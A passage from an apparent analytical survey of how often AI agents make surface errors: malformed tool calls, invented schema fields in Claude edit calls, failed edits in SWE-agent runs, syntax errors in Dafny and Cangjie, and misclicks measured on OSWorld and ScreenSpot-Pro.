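A count of zero schema errors under constrained decoding gives no information about the model, because an old model and a new one would both score zero.

### Recent models on ordinary tools

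Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, WildToolBench, from patterns in real user logs. It has 1,024 tasks, four in each of 256 conversations. The users in these conversations combine several requests, leave out details they mentioned earlier and change the subject. The researchers tested 57 models, each with its native format for tool calls. None completed all four tasks in more than 15% of the conversations.

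The paper also breaks down the errors of 16 of the models and concludes that the main difficulty of tool use has moved from syntax to meaning and logic. Wrong types account for only 1.1% to 3.5% of errors. GPT-4o solved 54.88% of the tasks and failed 462, so its 3.46% share of wrong types is 16 failures. Its other shares also convert to whole numbers, and the counts add up to 462, which suggests that each failed task has exactly one label. The same is true of GPT-5, which failed 521 tasks.

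| Label | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 25 | 83 |
| Wrong name or missing information | 100 | 68 |
| Wrong refusal | 56 | 36 |
| Redundant call | 67 | 165 |
| Call error | 53 | 53 |
| Early termination | 35 | 19 |
| Parameter type error | 16 | 7 |
| Parameter hallucination | 46 | 56 |
| Parameter value error | 64 | 34 |
| All failed tasks, out of 1,024 | 462 | 521 |

Type errors were rare across the 16 models. Hammer2.1-7B, a small model specialised in tool use, had the most, with 19 tasks affected. Wrong types caused GPT-4o to fail 1.6% of all tasks and GPT-5 to fail 0.7%. Wrong names also became less common between the two models, but GPT-5 failed more tasks overall, mostly because it made many unnecessary calls.

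Two things weaken the claim that the difficulty has "shifted". First, the breakdown has no model from the AgentBench period, and its oldest OpenAI model is GPT-4o, from 2024, so it describes recent models and gives little idea of how earlier ones performed. Second, type errors are only one way to break a schema. Some malformed calls may be counted under "call error", which did not change, or "parameter hallucination", which went up slightly.

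Zhu and colleagues found more formatting failures. They used language models to help classify the failures of four models across their benchmarks. Lack of reasoning was the largest category for three of the four, at 49% to 72% of failures. Parsing failure was the largest for DeepSeek-V3.2, at 37.8%, and made up 16.9% of failures for Gemini 3 Flash. Tool invocation errors, which include calls to tools that do not exist, accounted for 12.9% of failures for GPT-5 mini and 13.6% for Qwen3-235B. All four are 2025 models with native tool calling, and they ran with structured calls.

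These shares depend on the AI sorting, and they cannot be converted to rates without the number of failed runs. Even so, 37.8% is hard to reconcile with the idea that malformed output had disappeared by 2025. It may reflect how well DeepSeek-V3.2 fits that particular harness.

A third benchmark gives only partial support. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 1,638 conversations, many with vague, contradictory or impatient users. The best model, GPT-5.4, completed 37.3%. An AI judge read every failed run of four representative models. For all four, the most common failure was calling tools in the wrong order, typically changing a record before looking it up. Wrong arguments appeared mainly in small models, which often pasted the user's words into a field that required an identifier or made up a placeholder.

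That is consistent with strong models rarely making malformed tool calls, but Yang and colleagues' results cannot show how rare these calls are because none of their five categories is specifically for them.

### GPT-5 in the escape room

These benchmarks all use fairly conventional tools, such as booking systems, databases and public web services. Guo and colleagues used 270 escape-room tasks to test how agents handle procedures they cannot have learned. The agent inspects objects, works out what each tool needs from clues in the descriptions, and feeds the output of one tool into the next until it can open the exit. The tools do real computations, such as checksums and shortest paths. Difficulty is measured by the number of linked tools and items, which ranges from 5 to 25.

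The table shows how many calls per task lacked a required argument, on average, for six of the models. The last column is the result at difficulty 20 divided by the average number of tool calls at that level.

| Model | Difficulty 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | Per 100 calls at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.1 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
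| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 7.5 | 13.4 | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

GPT-5 left out a required argument about once in every eleven calls. It was the only one of the eleven models in this analysis to send a notable number of structurally broken requests, from 0.5 per task at the lowest difficulty to 2.0 at difficulty 20. The per-call rates are probably too low, because the call totals appear to include object inspections, for which Guo and colleagues did not count errors.

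A leading model of 2025 could make very few type errors on WildToolBench and still repeatedly malform calls to tools it had not seen before. Even though the server reported which arguments were right after each failed attempt, GPT-5 needed nearly five attempts at difficulty 5 to operate a tool whose inputs were all visible from the start, while the efficient models needed fewer than two.

GPT-5.4 is the best evidence in this data that such errors shrink. At difficulty 20, its rate of these errors is almost twenty times lower than GPT-5's, and its structural errors round to zero at every difficulty level. By contrast, Kimi-K2.5 left out arguments more than three times as often as its predecessor at difficulty 20.

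I would not read much into the Kimi result, for three reasons.

Guo and colleagues ran each of the 60 tasks at this level only once, so a few runs in which the agent repeated the same faulty call could account for the average. At difficulty 15 the order is reversed, with 0.2 errors for Kimi-K2.5 and 0.8 for Kimi-K2. Kimi-K2.5 also got much further at difficulty 20, resolving 66% of the steps against 32% for Kimi-K2, so it probably encountered more of the complicated tools.

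Agents may have omitted some arguments on purpose. The server gives feedback on every attempt, so an agent can send an incomplete call to find out what the tool requires. Guo and colleagues interpret GPT-5's numbers as a failure to list all the required arguments. That is plausible in most cases, but the error messages alone don't show whether an agent forgot an argument or left it out to test the tool.

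### Invented fields in newer Claude models

The clearest report of newer models doing worse is Ronacher's, from July 2026. In it, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 added invented fields to Pi's edit calls, which none of the older Claude models did.

Pi's tool accepts several replacements in one call, as a list called `edits`. Each replacement is an object with two fields, `oldText` and `newText`. The two newer models filled in both fields, then added many others, including `requireUnique`, `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes`, `cost` and an empty `oldText2`. The fault appeared only in some long sessions, after the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and composed an edit of several lines. A fresh request to edit a file never triggered it. Ronacher could reproduce it only with another user's transcripts. When he continued that user's session, Opus 4.8 failed around 20% of the time. Removing the model's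 earlier reasoning from the conversation halved the rate, and strict mode eliminated the fault in his runs.

He tried every OpenAI Codex model available to him and did not see it in any of them. He left out Anthropic's Fable because he suspected that its safety classifiers might silently reroute his requests to Opus.

Anyone with the transcripts can check those observations. The 20% comes from one session chosen because it showed the fault, so it doesn't estimate how often Opus 4.8 makes this error in general. The report does establish that, with the same tool, the newer models in his tests made an error that the older ones did not.

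He presents his explanation as a hypothesis. Anthropic probably trains its newer models in Claude Code or something very similar. Claude Code drops unknown fields, accepts alternative names, and prompts the model to try again if fragments of tool calls leak into its visible text. If training rewards the model whenever the task succeeds, and the harness quietly repairs sloppy calls, then a sloppy call gets the same reward as a clean one, and the model has no incentive to stop making them.

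Claude Code's edit tool also takes different arguments from Pi's: one old text, one new text, and an optional setting to replace every occurrence. Ronacher guesses that the model has learned to expect one more optional field after the new text. Pi's schema has no such field, so the model makes up a name each time.

Two details fit this explanation well. The invented fields appear right after the long replacement text, where either a closing brace or a comma can come next. Their names also vary from call to call, as they would if the model predicted a field there but no particular name for it. Ronacher remembers Opus 4.5 adapting very well to other edit tools, so the change would have come after that model.

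But he cannot see how Anthropic trains its models, and other explanations are possible. The nested list may be hard to write after several hundred tokens of escaped code, and the effect of removing the earlier reasoning suggests that something in the conversation matters as well as the training. An experiment could help separate these explanations by continuing the same session with an edit tool shaped like Claude Code's, without strict mode. If the hypothesis is right, Opus 4.8 should then stop inventing fields. Anthropic may be able to answer more directly, because Claude Code sends it telemetry when it detects leaked fragments of calls, and the company could count these by model in real use.

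## Counting syntax errors and failed edits in coding agents

A well-formed tool call can still contain invalid code. A parser or compiler can detect this automatically, whatever the task, but the count depends on when the check runs and what the harness does with the result.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, introduced the harness that Deng and colleagues later used for SWE-Bench Pro. They ran GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, on the 2,294 tasks of SWE-bench, which are based on real bug reports from 12 Python projects. It solved 286 of them (12.5%). Badly formatted actions were hardly a problem, but edits often failed. SWE-agent asks the model to try again after a malformed response, and only two runs, including those with Claude 3 Opus, ended because the model produced too many of these in a row. At least one edit failed in 1,185 of the GPT-4 Turbo runs (51.7%).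 Those runs had a median of three failed edits and a maximum of 33.

### How SWE-agent checks an edit

The agent edits a file by giving the first and last line to replace and the new text. The harness then does the following:

1. It applies the edit to the file.
2. It runs flake8, a program that inspects Python code without executing it, and asks only for eight kinds of error. These cover broken syntax, wrong indentation, undefined names, a repeated argument in a function definition and an unreadable file.
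3. If flake8 finds nothing, the edit stays and the agent sees the new version of the lines.
4. If flake8 finds an error, the harness restores the old file. The agent receives the error, the code as it would have looked, and the original code.

Yang and colleagues tried leaving out parts of that message. Without the rejected code, the agent repeated the same command more often. Without the original code, it had to look back at a view of the file from several turns earlier, and it sometimes based its next edit on the rejected version, which was more recent.

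A "failed edit" in their count is therefore an edit in which flake8 found a syntax error. A harness without that check would have let the same code into the file and recorded no failure.

Some of the rejected edits may have been reasonable. In one case, GPT-4 Turbo removed the argument `orientation_strategy` from a function's signature while the body still used it. Flake8 reported an undefined name, and the harness discarded the edit. The edit could have been the first half of a sensible two-step change, but the check allows such a change only if the agent edits the body first or makes both edits at once. The 51.7% probably includes more cases like this.

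The check still helps. On a subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with it and 15.0% without it, a difference of nine tasks. Six runs of the standard setup scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so the difference is probably not due to chance. When Yang and colleagues removed the edit command and left only ordinary shell commands, the score fell to 10.3%.

GPT-4o also assigned a category to each of 248 unsolved runs from the subset. In about 58 of them (23.4%), the agent got stuck in a loop of failing edits. In 52.0%, the agent changed the code successfully, but the solution was wrong or too narrow. Even in 2024, with a model that failed an edit in half of its runs, most failures had a cause other than loops of failing edits.

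### Why repeated failures are hard to escape

An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding. After one failed try, the chance dropped to 57.2%, and it fell further with each new failure. These figures imply that roughly one in five first tries failed. If *x* is the probability that the first try worked, then *x* + (1 − *x*) × 0.572 = 0.905, which gives *x* ≈ 0.78.

Yang and colleagues counted a recovery as successful when a series of failed edits led directly to a successful one, and as unsuccessful when the agent did anything else next. By this definition there were 810 successes and 555 failures. The definition is strict, because stopping to reread the file, which is often the right thing to do, counts as a failure. The successful recoveries came after 2.2 failed edits on average, and the unsuccessful ones after 5.6.

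They report that the odds of a successful edit fall after repeated failures but do not test why. One possible cause is selection. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 edits have just failed. Sixty are easy, with a 70% chance of success on each retry, and 40 are hard, with a 10% chance. The first retry fixes 46. The remaining 54 are mostly hard, so the second retry fixes only 30% of them, and the third fixes about 19% of the rest. The success rate falls even though each edit's chance of success stays the same.

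The other possibility is that the failures themselves make recovery less likely. Each rejected command stays in the conversation for a while, and a model that continues a text full of near-identical commands is likely to produce another one. The agent's habit of repeating the command or building on the rejected code fits this explanation. Both effects could easily be present. An evaluator could separate them by taking runs stuck after several failed edits and continuing each one twice, once with the full history and once with the failed attempts removed. If selection is the only effect, both copies should recover equally often.

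The answer affects comparisons between model generations. If earlier errors in the history make later ones more likely, a model that makes half as many first errors will have fewer than half as many long loops, because its errors have fewer chances to compound.

### Syntax errors in newer models

The largest drop in the evidence comes from a narrow task, writing annotations for programs in Dafny. This language has a built-in verifier that tries to prove a program correct, and the verifier needs annotations such as conditions that must hold before and after a function runs. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) removed the annotations from 110 Dafny programs and asked four models to write them again. Syntax errors made up 27% of outcomes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 1% for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025.

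The syntax errors in these percentages include names and types that the verifier could not resolve, as well as code that would not parse. The percentages are shares of all attempts, including failed repairs. In one of the two setups, a model got up to ten attempts at a program, with the verifier's error messages after each failure, and stopped when it succeeded. GPT-4 never solved 72 of the 110 programs in this setup, so these programs alone contributed 720 attempts. Opus 4.5, at its main setting, failed on four programs, which contributed 40. The same syntax error would count ten times if GPT-4 repeated it in every attempt at a program, so the 27% is not the chance that GPT-4 gets the syntax wrong on a new program.

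I doubt this explains a gap of 27 to 1, though. Both models had the same prompts, which included advice on avoiding syntax errors, and the same software corrected some recurring faults before the verifier ran. But the models come from different developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the comparison shows what a strong model of late 2025 could do rather than how one family of models progressed.

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) compares models within one family on much larger tasks. In each of its 48 tasks, an agent has to take a Python project from one release to the next, which means changing about 21 files on average. Another model, GPT-5 mini, gave each unsolved SWE-agent run a single label. The paper presents these labels as qualitative diagnostics and leaves comparing them with human labels to future work.

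GPT-5 rarely failed because of syntax or tool use. In more than 60% of its failures, it misread or did not follow the release notes. The smaller GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which OpenAI released on the same day, had more syntax errors, tool problems and wrong implementations. Older OpenAI models (o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o) more often got stuck in loops or gave up early. Among open models, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi-K2 mostly wrote wrong implementations, while DeepSeek-R1 often looped or failed in execution.

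A model's size affects how many syntax errors it makes, as well as its age. A company that replaces a large older model with a small new one could see more of these errors, even though each line of models is improving.

The SWE-EVO profile is also relevant to GPT-5's odd result in SWE-Bench Pro, where the "tool use" label covered 70% of its failures. Both studies used the same model and harness, but Le and colleagues allowed 100 model calls, twice the limit in Deng and colleagues' failure analysis. This supports the view that the limits and the way the labels worked produced most of that 70%, but it isn't proof, because the tasks and the AI judges also differed.

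Le and colleagues also report the share of patches that are valid and can be applied to the code. The table gives their percentages as numbers of tasks out of 48. OpenHands is another open-source harness for coding agents.

| Model | SWE-agent: patch applies | SWE-agent: solved | OpenHands: patch applies | OpenHands: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 | 3 | 47 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47 | 5 | 42 | 1 |
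| GPT-5 nano | 48 | 2 | 41 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 48 | 10 | 48 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 12 | 47 | 12 |
| GLM-4.7 | 47 | 19 | 48 | 2 |

With SWE-agent, the share of patches that apply can't show further progress, because GPT-4o already produced an applicable patch every time. SWE-agent builds the patch itself from the changes in the files, so an agent can fail many edits and still end with a patch that applies. The measure is also a poor guide to success. Patches from GLM-4.7, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, applied almost every time in both harnesses, but the model solved 19 tasks in one harness and 2 in the other.

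On the smaller tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, recent models seem to need little editing. Gupta and colleagues replayed their agents' edits and found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the whole patch in a single edit in 70% and 77% of runs, respectively. This is very different from looping on failed edits, but the replay includes only edits the harness accepted, so it would miss rejected attempts before the successful one.

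### Which tool errors are genuine

A coding agent also runs commands, and the obvious way to count its errors is to count commands that report failure. Every program returns a number when it finishes, called an exit code, and by convention zero means success. But a nonzero code can come from a harmless command, such as a text search that finds no match. A test program also returns a nonzero code when any test fails, even though finding failures is the reason the agent ran it.

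Gupta and colleagues therefore had an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, sort the calls that ended in an error, with the surrounding calls for context. It had four categories to choose from:

| Category | What it covers | Counts as genuine? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool invocation | The requested operation never started: unknown command, missing file, broken shell syntax, or an edit whose target text is not in the file | Yes |
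| Subprocess runtime | The program started and then crashed, for example with a Python error in a test script or a failed installation | Yes |
| Benign | A search without matches, failing tests, or a script that the agent wrote to show that the bug exists | No |
| Uncertain | An error with empty or cut-off output | No |

The genuine tool-error rate is the share of calls in the first two categories. In a hypothetical run of 100 calls, 12 return an error: four never started, two crashed, five were benign and one was uncertain. The raw error rate is 12% and the genuine rate is 6%. Gupta and colleagues report that the genuine count is substantially lower than the harness's raw count.

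The correction matters because models differ in how they test. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solve 80.8% of SWE-Bench Verified, but Opus increasingly runs the project's own tests in the second half of a run, while Gemini writes and runs small scripts almost from start to finish. A newer model that tests its work more thoroughly would have a higher raw error rate for that reason alone, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that it is less competent.

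Even the genuine rate includes errors that are not slips and can miss some that are. A call for a missing file may be a mistake about the project, and an installation may fail because of the machine. A crash in a trial script can be an easy way to learn how the code behaves. A syntax error that the agent writes into a source file does not count until something runs the file. The harness also drops some malformed calls before they run, which may keep them out of the rate. To compare generations, evaluators could report the tool-invocation category separately, which would be closer to a count of slips and take no extra work.

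### Cangjie, a language with little public code

The models in these studies mostly wrote Python, one of the languages with the most public code to learn from. *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on Cangjie, a language released in 2024 for apps on the HarmonyOS operating system. The researchers translated 248 small programming tasks from two Python benchmarks and recorded whether each answer compiled and whether it passed the tests.

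GPT-5, which rarely failed because of syntax in SWE-EVO, wrote code that compiled in 5.2% of the tasks. The next table shows how this changed when Cheng and colleagues gave the models help. The last two columns pool all the models in each setup, and the final column converts the share of failures into a share of all answers.

| Help | GPT-5: compiles | GPT-5: passes tests | Failures due to foreign syntax, all models | Same errors as a share of all answers |
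|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 4.8% | 83.9% | 80% |
| Short syntax reference in the prompt | 58.1% | 50.4% | 30.0% | 19% |
| Retrieved code examples | 37.1% | 33.9% | 56.6% | 47% |
| Retrieved documentation | 29.8% | 26.2% | 60.9% | 51% |
| Agent that can read documentation and run the compiler | 80.6% | 66.9% | 46.1% | 30% |

(The agent row pools four combinations of model and harness, and the other rows pool six models. GPT-5 was the strongest agent by a wide margin.)

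"Foreign syntax" means a construction from another language that the Cangjie compiler rejects. For example, the models wrote Python-style `if x > 0:`, but Cangjie requires parentheses around the condition. Almost all of GPT-5's code that compiled also passed the tests, so it usually knew how to solve the problem but could not write the solution in valid Cangjie.

Many of the Cangjie syntax errors that models make without a syntax reference look more like ignorance than slips. A model that has seen almost no Cangjie may not know the rule, and in Reason's scheme an action that correctly follows a wrong rule is a mistake. Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-5 the reference and, in a second version of the tasks, also a working Python solution to translate. On the shorter tasks, adding the Python solution lowered its compile rate from 67.1% to 45.1%. Ignorance is a weaker explanation for this drop because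 the Cangjie rules were in the prompt both times. The Python code apparently made the model revert to Python patterns. This resembles Ronacher's hypothesis about invented fields in edit calls, where a pattern from training also seems to have overridden the schema the model was given.

Each failed answer is also labeled only with the first failure observed, so later errors are not counted. With the syntax reference, calls to nonexistent library functions rose from 12.4% to 34.6% of failures, or from about 175 to 327 answers. More answers got past the first stage of the compiler, which made these errors visible. The reference is unlikely to have made the models worse at using the library.

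The study does not compare successive generations of any model family, so it is weak evidence on whether newer models write better Cangjie. It does show that the rate of syntax errors depends on both the model and the language. Opus 4.5 made almost no syntax errors in Dafny, which is also a specialised language. But the Dafny programs were complete except for the annotations, and the prompts contained code patterns to follow, whereas the models writing Cangjie without help had to write everything from a description.

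### Errors that the agent repairs

Most of these counts include errors that did no lasting damage. In SWE-agent, 113 of the 286 solved runs contained a failed edit that the agent then got past. (That is 39.5%, although the percentage beside the count in the paper is 31.5%, so one of the two is wrong.)

GPT-4 Turbo solved 113 of the 1,185 tasks in which at least one edit failed (9.5%) and 173 of the other 1,109 (15.6%). If it had solved both groups at the higher rate, it would have solved about 72 more tasks, raising its score from 12.5% to 15.6%. This estimate is probably too high, because harder tasks need more and longer edits, which give more chances for an edit to fail. If the published percentage is right and the count is wrong, the gap between the two groups is larger, with success rates of 7.6% and 17.7%. In either case, the agent failed to solve more than four fifths of the tasks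 in which no edit failed.

Repair can also use many tokens. As an agent, GPT-5 used about 392,000 tokens on each of the shorter Cangjie tasks and passed the tests in 84.8% of them. Cheng and colleagues then gave GPT-5 the syntax reference and had it write ten separate answers to each task without tools. At least one answer was correct in 96.3% of the tasks, and this method used about 46,000 tokens per task. It only works if there are tests to pick out the correct answer. Still, a large share of the agent's tokens went to repairing surface errors that a fresh attempt often avoided.

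Newer models seem to make better use of error messages. In the Dafny study, GPT-4 solved 17.3% of the programs on its first attempt and 34.5% after up to nine repairs, while Opus 4.5 went from 45.5% to 96.4%. Faria and colleagues suggest that older models are limited in how well they can use repeated feedback. However, the feedback covered far more than syntax. Opus 4.5 failed on more than half of its first attempts, but only 1% of all its attempts had syntax errors, so nearly all of those failures must have come from annotations that were valid Dafny but did not let the verifier complete the proof.

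## Counting misclicks in graphical interfaces

Unlike failed edits, misclicks usually leave no error message in the logs. To count them, evaluators have to read whole runs or test the model on screenshots where they already know the right place to click.

### How a screenshot becomes a click

A single click takes several steps:

1. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, often after shrinking it.
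2. The model chooses an element, and may name it in its written reasoning.
3. The model writes an action with coordinates, such as `click(1000, 600)`, which count pixels from the top left corner of the image.
4. The harness converts the coordinates to the scale of the real screen and performs the click.
5. The harness takes a new screenshot, and the loop starts again.

Researchers call the step from a described element to its position on the screen "grounding".

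Suppose the screen measures 1920 × 1080 pixels and the harness shrinks the screenshot to 1280 × 720. A "Save" button, 80 pixels wide and 30 high, has its centre at (1500, 900) on the real screen and at (1000, 600) in the screenshot. If the model writes `click(1000, 600)`, the harness multiplies both coordinates by 1.5 and clicks the button. This can go wrong in four ways.

The model may choose the wrong element, for example by clicking "Save as template" because it takes that for the right button. The click lands where the model meant it to, so this error is a mistake in Reason's scheme.

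In a slip, the model chooses the right element but gives the wrong coordinates. If it writes 611 instead of 600 for the vertical position, the click lands 16.5 pixels too low, just below the button. In one example from *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), a model correctly described a "Notifications" entry as sitting between two other entries in a sidebar, then gave coordinates for a different spot.

If the harness does not scale the coordinates, it clicks 500 pixels too far left and 300 too high, although the model made no error.

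**The page changes before the click.** If a banner loads and pushes the button down while the model is still writing its action, the click lands where the button used to be. The model aimed correctly for the screenshot it saw, so this isn't a slip either.

A misclick is clearly the model's slip only when the model chose the right target but clicked in the wrong place, and an evaluator needs the model's reasoning to recognise this. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how graphical-interface agents fail, labels a failure a "grounding error" only when the reasoning shows that the intended target was correct.

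Studies that use other definitions get different results. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) labels imprecise execution and choosing the wrong element separately. In runs from 12 agents, imprecise execution (105 cases) was more common than choosing the wrong element (64), though one error can carry several labels. In *ConClick* (2026), which covers ten models and five datasets, most incorrect clicks land on another element, and different models repeatedly hit the same wrong ones. That suggests confusion between similar elements more than random inaccuracy. But slight inaccuracy could produce the same pattern, because a click that misses "Save" by a few pixels can land on the button below it, and two models that both miss slightly will often hit the same neighbour.

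### OSWorld in 2024

The best-known count of misclicks in full runs comes from *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop inside a virtual machine. Students who did not know the software completed 72.36% of the tasks. The best agent, GPT-4 working only from a text list of the elements on the screen and their positions, completed 12.24%. GPT-4V, which could see images, completed 5.26% from screenshots alone and 12.17% when it also received the list.

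Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed runs by GPT-4V agents and found that inaccurate clicks were the most common error, occurring in more than 75% of the runs. The agents had often written down detailed and correct steps before missing the target, so many of these clicks were slips. Misclicks also led to two other frequent errors. Some agents kept adjusting and missing until they ran out of steps, while others accidentally opened an unrelated program or a pop-up and couldn't get back to the task.

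This is a share of failures, but it can be roughly converted into a rate per run because GPT-4V failed between 88% and 95% of the tasks, depending on its input. If the 550 runs are representative, at least two thirds of all its runs contained an inaccurate click. Accurate clicks would not necessarily have made those runs succeed, because the agents also lacked knowledge of the software. One agent that had to reduce the brightness of an image in the editor GIMP tried menus at random until it reached the 15-step limit.

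Scaling may also have contributed. On a tenth of the tasks, Xie and colleagues shrank the screenshots but still expected coordinates for the full-size screen. The agent did worse as the image got smaller, and they suggest this mismatch as a possible reason. When the agent instead picked from numbered boxes drawn on the screenshot, so that it didn't have to write coordinates, shrinking the image to 40% of its width and height improved the results. This fits their explanation, but a tenth of the benchmark is only about 37 tasks.

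### Measuring click accuracy directly

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests only the click. The benchmark has 1,581 screenshots from 23 professional programs and three operating systems, each with one instruction, such as "delete file or folder". Experienced users of the software drew a box around the correct element. A model scores a hit if the point it gives falls inside that box, or if it gives a box of its own whose centre does. Because the evaluator knows the target and every model gets the same 1,581 attempts, the share of misses is a true error rate per click.

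The targets cover 0.07% of the screenshot on average, which on a 1920 × 1080 screen would be a square of about 38 pixels on each side. Icons without text were especially hard to find. OS-Atlas-7B, the best model at launch, which specialised in grounding, found 28.1% of the targets with text and 4.0% of the icons.

When Li and colleagues cropped the image around the same model's first guess and asked it again, its score rose from 18.9% to 40.2%. The score reached 48.1% when GPT-4o proposed regions where the element might be and OS-Atlas searched them. GPT-4o hit almost nothing when it had to give coordinates itself, but it could roughly predict where in a program a button would be. Much of the difficulty in early 2025 therefore came from the size of the image rather than an inability to recognise the element.

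Later models did better. In *GUI-Spotlight* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model that zooms in repeatedly reached 52.8%. The latest scores come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model.

| Model | Published | Second look at a cropped image? | Hits | Misses out of 1,581 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | early 2025 | No | 0.8% | 1,568 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | early 2025 | No | 18.9% | 1,282 |
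| OS-Atlas-7B, guided by GPT-4o | early 2025 | Yes | 48.1% | 821 |
| GUI-Spotlight | October 2025 | Yes | 52.8% | 746 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | No tools | 76.9% | 365 |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | No tools | 87.3% | 201 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | No tools | 92.7% | 115 |

The miss counts are calculated from the percentages. The miss rate fell about elevenfold, from 81.1% for the best model at launch to 7.3% for GPT-6 Astra. It fell by two thirds between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, two successive models from one developer.

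The gap may be overstated, because OpenAI ran the 2026 tests itself and reports the best score at any level of reasoning effort. Li and colleagues also published the screenshots and answers in 2025, so some of them may have ended up in training data. But neither reason seems enough to explain a gap of this size.

A 7.3% miss rate is still high for an agent that clicks many times. If every click were as hard as these and the misses were independent, the agent would make 20 clicks without a miss only 22% of the time. Most real clicks are easier. Targets in the older ScreenSpot benchmark covered 2.01% of the image on average, nearly thirty times the share these targets covered.

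### What goes wrong in OSWorld 2.0

Scores on full desktop tasks also rose. XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, re-released the benchmark in 2025 (*Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025). By July 2026 the leading agents scored above 85% on the new version, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), higher than the students' score on the original tasks.

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) is therefore a harder test. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original tasks. An agent might have to file an expense claim by collecting receipts from an inbox, checking them against a bank account and reacting to an email that arrives halfway through. When the test was introduced in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full and earned 54.8% of the partial credit. Among the models whose results were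 plotted by task length, none completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

Yuan and colleagues read runs from all the models they tested and conclude that the agents mostly do not fail for want of basic ability to click or write code. They name five causes:

- Agents miss information in the instructions, on the screen or in messages. In a purchasing task, new chat messages changed the budget and the rules, and agents carried on with the old ones.
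- Agents act too late on a screen that keeps changing.
- Agents lack knowledge of the field. One read an engineering drawing and built a plausible bracket with the wrong geometry.
- Agents don't check their work before submitting it, or notice a problem and leave it.
- Agents lose details that they collected early in a long run.

Only the second cause still produces misclicks. In a travel-booking task, a promotional pop-up moves around the page. The agent sees the close button and aims at it, but the pop-up has moved by the time the click arrives. Yuan and colleagues call this a timing failure, which is the fourth fault in the "Save" example rather than a slip. Screens change continuously in 6 of the 108 tasks.

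Their analysis is weaker evidence about how often agents still misclick. They give no count for any of the five causes. They did label whether each run of three models handled or failed one of ten kinds of challenge, but accurate clicking is not one of the ten. If a misclick made a run fail before it reached the challenge, the run would be labeled "untested", as would runs that failed for any other unrelated reason.

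The agents also had fewer chances to misclick, because they often avoided the mouse. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, file operations and direct calls to programs. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and the same share on the graphical interface. Across the models, clicks made up 27.4% of all actions and terminal commands 24.7%. GPT-5.5's approach caused other errors, such as overwriting a protected row when it edited the raw contents of a spreadsheet file.

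The best score has since risen above 20.6%. By late 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page listed Claude Opus 5 twice with the same settings, at 44.33% and 31.43%. The page did not explain the difference, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

In *MatToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on materials science software, misclicks were still the most frequent failure of ByteDance's model Doubao-seed-1-8 when it worked through the graphical interface. In one task, the agent had to place two spectra side by side in a program that had several toolbars with similar icons. It kept clicking the wrong icon and had 19 data grids open by step 40.

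*GUI vs. CLI* (2026) shows how a study's error categories can obscure misclicks. Annotators assigned one main cause to each of 80 failed GPT-5.4 runs, attributing 61.3% to problems carrying out the workflow and 38.7% to problems finding the right control. Neither category is specific to misclicks, so any that occurred must be included in these figures.

### Better pointing or better noticing?

An agent can do better on desktop tasks by misclicking less often or by noticing and correcting its misclicks. ScreenSpot-Pro measures pointing accuracy almost in isolation because the model never sees the result of its click, so the improvement on that benchmark comes from better pointing.

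There is less evidence on whether agents notice their misclicks. About 30% of the inspected graphical runs in MatToolBench contained at least one grounding error, and the agent corrected itself in half of those, but no comparable figure exists for an older model. Agents in 2024 sometimes noticed a misclick and adjusted, but missed again because they still couldn't hit the target.

Yuan and colleagues also found that every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing errors. They see this as a weakness, because the agents left many errors uncorrected. The low share also makes it unlikely that newer agents misclick as often as older ones and simply fix the mistakes, although a quick second click might not be counted as a repair.

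If an agent misses a fraction *m* of its clicks and repairs a fraction *r* of the misses, then roughly *m*(1 − *r*) of its clicks are misses that go unrepaired. If both models repair half their misses, their miss rates on ScreenSpot-Pro give 11.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.7% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol would have to repair 84% of its misses to match GPT-6 Astra without missing less often.

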